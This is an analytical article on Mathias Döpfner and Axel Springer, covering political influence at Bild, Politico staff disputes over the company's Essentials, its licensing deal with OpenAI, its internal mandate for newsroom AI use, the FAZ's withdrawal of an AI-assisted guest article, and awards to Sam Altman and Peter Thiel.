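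Irony and anger may explain the insults, but not the messages about the FDP, which contain a practical request and a political plan. German law allows a publisher to set a newspaper's political line, so an owner who favours the FDP could say so in print or have his paper endorse it. But Döpfner made his request in private, so Bild's readers could not take it into account. Reichelt also had reason to comply, since the company had let him keep his job six months earlier. The messages do not show that he did what Döpfner asked, and only a study of Bild's coverage could settle that.

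The suspicion returned in July 2026, when commentators in taz wrote that Axel Springer was turning against the chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and wanted to see the far-right AfD in government. Two months later Döpfner rejected any coalition with the AfD or the Left party, in an interview reported by Knauth (2026) in *Springer-Chef Döpfner über Medien*. But he objected to talk of a "firewall" against the AfD, which he said insults voters and creates martyrs, and he opposed ruling out a minority government that seeks votes from all parties. Knauth also quotes him as saying that journalists may comment passionately but should not educate their readers, and that "we are not activists". He added that he had always made it a principle not to comment on election results, although he had tried to influence an election through Bild.

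### Politico and the Essentials

The dispute at Politico concerned the opinion articles Döpfner published there and the Essentials, Axel Springer's written principles, which go back to its founder. When the company bought Politico in 2021, Döpfner compared the Essentials to a constitution that applies to every employee and said that people who fundamentally disagreed with them should not work for the company, according to Jewish Currents' *Will Politico's New Owner Allow Criticism of Israel?* The company told the Jewish Telegraphic Agency that employees outside Germany did not have to sign the Essentials in their contracts.

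In October 2025 Döpfner wrote in Politico that European aid to the Palestinians had helped fund terrorism and that Europe was on the "wrong side of history" in restricting aid to Israel. In March 2026 he called on Europe to support the United States and Israel in their war with Iran. In April Politico employees in Europe and America sent a letter to Jonathan Greenberger, the incoming editor-in-chief. According to Semafor, they wrote that Döpfner's repeated use of Politico "to promote his political agenda" risked looking like editorial slant. They asked for a disclaimer on every opinion article, a rigorous standards review of his pieces with any errors corrected, and the removal of material promoting the company's values from Politico's offices.

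Executives met the staff the following Monday. Semafor, citing a source familiar with the meeting, reported a fairly conciliatory response, including talks about how to make clear that Döpfner did not speak for Politico. Jewish Insider's *Politico's owner, Axel Springer, doubles down on corporate principles* (2026), which draws on a recording, describes a harsher one. Döpfner promised to write "more in the future, not less". He said nobody had to sign the Essentials, but "nobody should work for Axel Springer despite the essentials", and anyone who did not find them attractive should look for another employer. He added that supporting Israel's right to exist did not rule out criticising its government.

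In the sharpest exchange, a reporter objected to Döpfner's description of Iran as an aggressor that was systematically pursuing nuclear weapons, saying that Politico's own journalists would have to back up such a statement. Döpfner answered that both points were too obvious to need proof. The reporter had the better argument on the nuclear point. Iran had enriched uranium far beyond what power stations need, but as late as March 2025 American intelligence agencies judged that it was not building a weapon. An opinion writer can dispute that judgement but should mention it.

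Döpfner argues that neutrality is a pretence. He told Semafor in February 2026 that a publisher who claims to be objective "starts with a lie", and that readers trust a company more if it states its values. Greenberger supported him on the call, saying "He's not going to tell me what to do" and arguing that the Essentials even require critical coverage of Israel, NATO and free trade. There is some evidence for this independence. Jewish Insider notes that in the preceding weeks Politico had published a sympathetic profile of Francesca Albanese, a UN rapporteur and fierce critic of Israel, and that Döpfner had not publicly commented on it.

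The employees' case does not depend on Döpfner having changed a news story. Politico sells reporting to people on all sides of political fights, and its reporters need sources who trust them to be fair. A source who sees the owner's views in the same publication may doubt that fairness, whatever the editor promises. A disclaimer would help, but it would not change who appoints the editor. Döpfner's advice to look for another job also makes it harder for employees to object internally. In September he again dismissed his journalists' concerns, this time about an award to the investor Peter Thiel, according to *Döpfner's Thiel Tribute* (Darcy, 2026). Neither side has published figures on readers' trust.

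Axel Springer also revised the Essentials that spring. The new list appears in Jones's hostile column *At The Telegraph, journalist support for Israel is now mandatory*.

| Subject | 2021 (Jewish Currents) | 2026 (Jones) |
|---|---|---|
| Political order | Freedom, the rule of law, democracy and a united Europe | Freedom, freedom of expression, the rule of law and democracy |
| Israel | Support for the Jewish people and Israel's right to exist | Support for Israel's right to exist, and opposition to all antisemitism |
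| Alliances | The transatlantic alliance | The transatlantic alliance |
| Economy | A free market economy and its social responsibility | A free-market economy |

Both lists also contain a rejection of political and religious extremism. The most striking change is the removal of "a united Europe", about a month after Axel Springer agreed to buy The Telegraph, which had supported Brexit. The Globalist had argued that Döpfner could not both keep a pro-European principle and promise not to interfere at the paper. According to taz, the company said it made the revision to adapt to its international business.

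Dropping the principle removed that conflict and spared The Telegraph's journalists a commitment that many of its readers would reject. The company had changed its principles before, replacing German reunification with European unity after 1990. But the latest change weakens Döpfner's comparison of the principles to a constitution, because the owners could drop one when it became inconvenient for an acquisition. They kept the principle about Israel, which the company calls non-negotiable. Jones's word "mandatory" is too strong if it means journalists must sign a pledge, but Döpfner had told Politico's staff that people who question that principle might not be a good fit.

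## Artificial intelligence in his public agenda, 2023 to 2026

On 28 February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Döpfner wrote to Axel Springer's staff about job cuts and artificial intelligence. He wrote that AI could make independent journalism "better than it ever was — or simply replace it", according to DW's *Axel Springer to cut jobs, warns AI could replace journalism* (2023).

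He expected computers to become better than journalists at aggregating information and machines to take over more of production. The announcement of the new strategy, reproduced in n4b.hu's *Axel Springer presents future strategy for BILD and WELT*, quotes him as calling production a "by-product" of journalism. He reserved exclusive news, investigations, original commentary and features for people, along with working out the "true motives" behind events. "Only those who create the best original content will survive," he wrote in the letter, quoted in *The owner of Insider and Politico tells journalists* (Cooban, 2023).

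His prediction about aggregation has held up well. At a security conference in Las Vegas in August 2026, OpenAI unexpectedly gave details of a hacking attack. RuntimeWire, a small project that uses AI to research, write and edit its articles, published the story more than three hours before any reporter in the hall. Schuler (2026) notes in *Wie kann man die KI füttern, ohne selbst gefressen zu werden?* that RuntimeWire had sent nobody to the conference and interviewed no one. This strengthens Döpfner's case for exclusive reporting, but it also means that attending a company's announcement now gives reporters little advantage.

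In June 2023 Döpfner announced in an internal podcast that Axel Springer would set up a team to buy or invest in AI companies. He was most interested in technology that could threaten the group's income from advertising, online shopping and journalism. If somebody wanted to kill journalism, he said, "let us journalists do it ourselves". The Decoder's *Axel Springer announces first AI-related layoffs* (2023), which draws on a Reuters report, adds that his model was StepStone, one of the sites he had bought when classified ads moved online. He also told CNN that year that he saw AI as a potential friend of journalism, not a structural enemy.

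### The cuts at Bild

In his February letter, Döpfner asked the German business to improve its results by about €100 million within three years, through higher revenue and lower costs. He announced significant cuts in production, layout, proofreading and administration. He promised not to reduce what he called the journalistic core of reporters, authors and specialist editors, but said the company would also part with newsroom staff whose skills no longer fitted.

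The details for Bild followed in June. The paper would drop six of its 18 regional editions, close two thirds of its regional offices and manage its regional reporters from Berlin. Cooban (2023) reports in *Germany's biggest newspaper is cutting 20% of jobs* that the FAZ put the loss at about 200 of roughly 1,000 jobs, while the company gave only a low three-digit number.

Axel Springer gave conflicting explanations for the job losses in the restructuring. It told employees that it was starting an "AI offensive" and had to part with colleagues whose tasks "are replaced by AI and/or processes in the digital world". It added that AI would soon be able to lay out the whole printed newspaper. But a Bild spokesperson told CNN that the job losses had nothing to do with AI.

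The spokesperson was probably closer to the truth about most of the 200 jobs. A publisher that closes regional offices and editions needs fewer people with or without AI, and the company said the layout software was not ready yet. The savings target and the decline of print are enough to explain the cuts. But the flat denial was misleading, because management had told staff that AI would eliminate some of their jobs.

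Journalists' organisations objected to the cuts, whatever their cause. Frank Überall, chairman of the German Journalists' Association, said that less regional reporting would mean fewer readers, and called it "economically extremely stupid" to slaughter the group's cash cow, according to NUNS's *Germany* (2023). Christoph Schmitz of the trade union ver.di argued that digital journalism needs more people in newsrooms and that AI cannot take over their creativity or responsibility. The union also pointed to the group's profit of about €750 million in 2022. Axel Springer could therefore afford to keep the jobs, but most of the group's profit had been coming from classifieds, so the figure does not show that Bild's regional editions were profitable.

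### Selling articles to OpenAI and Microsoft

On 13 December 2023 Axel Springer and OpenAI announced a licensing deal. OpenAI's *Partnership with Axel Springer to deepen beneficial use of AI in journalism* (2023) names four titles: Politico, Business Insider, Bild and Welt. ChatGPT can answer questions about the news with summaries of their articles, including paywalled ones, along with the source's name and a link to the full text. OpenAI may also use articles from the group to train its models, and it agreed to support Axel Springer's own AI projects.

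OpenAI pays a single sum for older articles and regular fees for current ones, with more for especially popular content. The Financial Times put the value at "tens of millions of euros" a year, according to The Decoder's *Axel Springer and OpenAI license agreement is worth "tens of millions"* (2023). That is between 0.5% and 2.5% of the group's 2022 revenue of €3.9 billion. But the articles already existed, so nearly all of it is profit, and it matters more to the much smaller company that remained after the split. The contract reportedly runs for three years, so it would be due for renewal in December 2026.

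Axel Springer and OpenAI both called their deal the first of its kind. OpenAI already had a similar agreement with the Associated Press, so the deal was at most the first with a publishing house. Confino (2023), in *Sam Altman's OpenAI agrees to pay German media giant Axel Springer*, more cautiously described it as one of the first cases of an AI developer paying a media company for its content.

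The deal gave OpenAI text and, according to The Decoder, could also keep a large publisher from suing. The Decoder thought it likely that OpenAI had already trained its models on Axel Springer's articles without permission. Axel Springer had blocked OpenAI's crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, so it had something to withhold. This put it in a stronger position than in 2014, when withholding extracts from Google lost it readers and barely affected Google.

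The deal could reduce subscriptions. A reader who gets the main points of a paid Politico article from ChatGPT may follow the link and subscribe, or may no longer see a reason to. Axel Springer could not know which would be more common when it sold the licence. The contract is not exclusive, so the company can at least sell the same articles to other AI companies.

Axel Springer is both a supplier to the AI industry and a customer of it. In April 2024 the company and Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, extended an existing partnership to cover advertising, AI, content and cloud computing. They planned chat services based on Axel Springer's journalism, and the publisher agreed to move important business software to Microsoft's cloud. That October Microsoft named Axel Springer among the publishers supplying Copilot Daily, a spoken news summary produced with AI.

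Döpfner had earlier proposed a different arrangement, telling the Financial Times in June 2023 that AI companies should pay according to how much they use a publisher's work, as in the music business. This would require them to disclose that use. He called a flat annual fee the second-best option because small local papers would find it harder to negotiate one, and he wanted publishers to find a solution together. Six months later Axel Springer signed its own contract with OpenAI. It had good reason to do so while OpenAI was keen to pay, but the contract did nothing for the local papers he had worried about.

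### The course of the New York Times

Two weeks after Axel Springer announced its deal, The New York Times, led by publisher A. G. Sulzberger, sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles without permission. The Times says it had spent tens of millions of dollars on the case by September 2026. Eight other American newspapers, including the Chicago Tribune, filed a similar suit in April 2024.

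Sulzberger told a congress of news publishers in Marseille in June 2026 that AI companies had built their business on something like an original sin, by taking articles without permission or adequate pay and answering people's questions so fully that nobody needs to visit the newspaper. "We are not anti-tech. We are anti-theft," he said. The Times does license its work when it likes the terms. In 2025 it agreed to let Amazon use its articles for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year, roughly the lower end of what Axel Springer was said to get from OpenAI.

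Both publishers sell to AI companies, and they disagree mainly about how to get a good price. Döpfner secured income early and at little cost, though the contract helps only Axel Springer. Sulzberger is spending heavily on a case that he could lose, but a victory would also help publishers too small to sue.

They differ more clearly on how newsrooms should use the technology. Sulzberger told Wired in July 2026 that a newspaper need not be the first to adopt it and might do better to experiment and learn. His example was a reporter covering the war in Gaza who used AI to search millions of images for bomb craters and then checked the remaining images himself. He criticised publishers that had let AI write and publish articles, some under invented bylines. The AP's rules, updated the same month, allow AI to help with early research, transcription, translation and headlines if a journalist checks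 and edits the results, according to Schuler.

### Instructions to staff

At a meeting of 100 executives in Berlin in June 2025, Döpfner said that "AI is the new digital" and set a goal of doubling Axel Springer's value within five years. He wanted to build a fast-growing, high-margin AI business as a hedge, alongside journalism and marketing businesses such as Idealo, according to MediaPost's *Axel Springer Hopes To Build A New AI-Driven Business*. He also declared that the business model of maximising clicks and advertising was over. He said the company should win readers who come to its sites directly, because dependence on search engines and social media was a weakness.

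Döpfner addressed the whole workforce on 16 July. According to *Axel Springer's A.I. Edict* (Darcy, 2025), it was the first such meeting since the classifieds had left the group, and he described the remaining company as smaller, more focused and free of debt. He told employees they would no longer have to justify using AI: "You only have to explain if you didn't use AI."

TheWrap's *CEO of Europe's Largest Publisher Mandates AI Use in Newsrooms* reports that Döpfner also said employees must check two or three times that AI output is true, and that they answer for a mistake exactly as if they had made it without AI. He said mistakes were inevitable and the company would have to apologise for them. He saw no need to tell readers when AI had been used, since journalists don't report that they used Google either. He used ChatGPT for analysis and opinion articles. After a conference in Sun Valley,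 he recorded his impressions and had ChatGPT turn them into a report for his executives, which he thought was the most perfect document he had ever sent.

He also told the staff that traffic to the group's sites had fallen significantly once Google began answering queries with AI summaries. TheWrap calls this direct traffic, but he must have meant visits from search, because a summary on Google does not affect someone who goes straight to bild.de. He had written to Eric Schmidt about this danger in 2014, and it is more serious now because readers can get the answer as well as the headline without leaving Google.

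The comparison with a search engine is weak because a journalist who finds a document through Google still reads it and writes the article, whereas ChatGPT can write the article. The duty to check everything is sensible, but it takes some of the time AI is supposed to save. A company that asks people to explain why they did not use AI also gives them a reason to hurry.

Döpfner left the detailed rules to each publication. Business Insider's editor-in-chief, Jamie Heller, issued hers in September 2025, as Roush (2025) notes in *Business Insider and its ChatGPT writing guidelines*. She allowed journalists to use ChatGPT even for first drafts, provided that the final work was their own. At Politico, management also had to follow a union contract that already required advance notice of new AI tools and human oversight of them. In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that the company had broken the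 contract with automatic summaries of live political events and a tool that wrote reports for subscribers.

Business Insider had also cut about a fifth of its staff in May 2025. Its chief executive, Barbara Peng, blamed drops in traffic outside the site's control and announced in the same message that it was committing fully to AI. As at Bild, AI was part of the plan for the smaller newsroom, though it had not been shown to replace the people who left. At Business Insider, however, AI may also have contributed to the cuts by keeping readers on Google.

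### The Voigt article

In August 2025 the FAZ, where Döpfner had started out as a critic, published a guest article about the dangers of smartphones for children. It appeared under the name of Mario Voigt, the Christian Democrat premier of Thuringia. The transparency group FragDenStaat later ran Voigt's speeches and articles through a program that estimates how much of a text AI has written. The group concluded that AI had apparently generated most of them, including an entire speech for Auschwitz remembrance day.

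Such programs make mistakes, so their percentages are not proof. FragDenStaat's other finding is stronger evidence. The FAZ article quoted three scientists, but the group could not find any of the quotations in the scientists' books or online articles, according to *Unendlich leer* (Gärtner, 2026). Language models often invent plausible quotations. The FAZ said it had learned only after publication that AI had been involved, and removed the article from its website.

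Döpfner attacked the deletion in Die Welt on 12 June 2026. He said Google's AI had written the whole commentary after he told it to be polemical about the FAZ. The commentary called the FAZ's conduct a "post-moral crusade" and compared media that resist AI to a stagecoach lobby trying to ban the car. Fromm (2026), in *Text ohne Autor*, pointed out that the AI came from the company Döpfner used to fight. Döpfner had also told his staff a year earlier that Axel Springer would never say an article was made with the help of AI, but the point of this commentary depended on disclosing that.

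There are good arguments on his side. Politicians have always signed texts that other people wrote. In *Nehmt den Boomern das Internet weg*, Grimberg (2026) suggested that many articles should carry a warning that they may contain work by aides or press officers, and reported that Karsten Wildberger, the federal minister for digital affairs, had also used AI for guest articles. The German Press Council, the industry's self-regulatory body, considers labels for AI texts unnecessary because newsrooms are fully responsible for what they publish. The Wall Street Journal took a similar view in August, when it emerged that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had used AI for an opinion article. Its opinion editor, Paul Gigot, said that what mattered was whether the opinion was really Druckenmiller's.

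The media researcher Vera Katzenberger made the case against Döpfner in DW's *AI scandal rocks the German media* (2026). She argued that people read commentary for a particular author's judgement, so they could well regard an undisclosed AI text as deception. AI, she said, has no values, political position or sense of responsibility. Her comments were mainly about Stephan-Andreas Casdorff, a former editor-in-chief of the Berlin newspaper Tagesspiegel, who admitted that month to using AI for his opinion pieces. The paper suspended his column and took several articles offline. He returned in September, at first as a moderator.

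Her argument is stronger for a professional commentator than for a premier, since few readers expect a premier to write his own articles. If Voigt had only used ChatGPT where others use a speechwriter, deleting the article would have been excessive. But the article contained three sets of untraceable quotations. Döpfner told his own staff that whoever uses AI must check that the result is true and answer for it if it is not. Voigt's article fails that test, and the FAZ was right to withdraw it.

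In March the Press Council publicly censured Axel Springer's Business Insider for an AI-generated report about a mother working from home with a toddler, which the site had published under an author's name. Business Insider later deleted the report.

### Awards for Altman and Thiel

In 2025 the company gave its Axel Springer Award to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for bringing AI into everyday life with ChatGPT. For 2026 it chose Peter Thiel, co-founder of the data company Palantir, partly for his contribution to the "resilience of democracies".

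In *Axel Springer und die Techmilliardäre*, an article for the German campaign group LobbyControl, Anhold (2026) finds that reason ironic because Thiel has questioned whether freedom and democracy are still compatible. More broadly, Anhold criticizes Axel Springer for earning money from exclusive events where business and politics meet, while its newspapers are supposed to cover both critically. Wildberger, the minister whose department deals with AI, opened the ceremony for Altman.

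The company answered that the award recognises exceptional entrepreneurial, technological and social impact and does not endorse the winner's politics. It added that the award leaves room for critical questions and that editors-in-chief alone decide what their titles publish. The first point has some support, as the 2019 winner was Shoshana Zuboff, a fierce critic of the technology companies' business model.

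The reply does not address money, the more serious problem in Altman's case. Axel Springer honoured him while OpenAI, which he runs, was paying it. Microsoft's Satya Nadella received the award in October 2023, half a year before Microsoft and Axel Springer extended their partnership. None of this shows that an editor softened a story, but a reporter at Die Welt or Politico who investigates OpenAI is investigating a business partner that the owner has publicly celebrated.

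Journalists in the group protested against the choice of Thiel. Döpfner told the German news agency dpa that Thiel was "probably by far the most influential German of our time", according to *Springer-Chef Döpfner über Medien*. This defence is consistent, because the award is meant to recognise influence, but it is a poor answer to anyone who objects to how Thiel uses his, and it does not explain the reference to democracy.

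### The interview of September 2026 and The Telegraph

The same dpa interview, published on 3 September 2026, covered AI, politics and the company's plans. Döpfner wanted journalists to see themselves as creators, driven above all by curiosity about the facts. This fits his 2023 letter, in which he described creation as the core of the work and production as a by-product.

He also said he wants to turn The Telegraph into a "Global Telegraph", starting with readers in Australia, America and India. He then asked whether language was still a natural limit for a newspaper, as Knauth (2026) records in *Springer-Chef Döpfner*. Publishing a newspaper in several languages every day would hardly be profitable with human translators alone, so the plan's later stages probably depend on AI.

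These letters, speeches and interviews deal with publishing and are not evidence of his views on the safety of advanced AI or on laws such as the EU's AI Act. His call for AI companies to disclose their use of articles was about payment.

When Axel Springer completed the purchase of The Telegraph in June, it promised an "AI-powered transformation". The October 2026 plan would cut roughly 100 jobs at the paper. At Bild, Döpfner could point to shrinking print sales and results that had to improve. He can hardly claim that cuts are necessary at The Telegraph, which he had described to dpa a month earlier as highly profitable, with almost a million digital subscribers. There can still be good reasons to cut some jobs at a profitable paper and spend the money on expansion abroad. The number of reporters among the 100 will show whether he is keeping his promise to protect the journalistic core.
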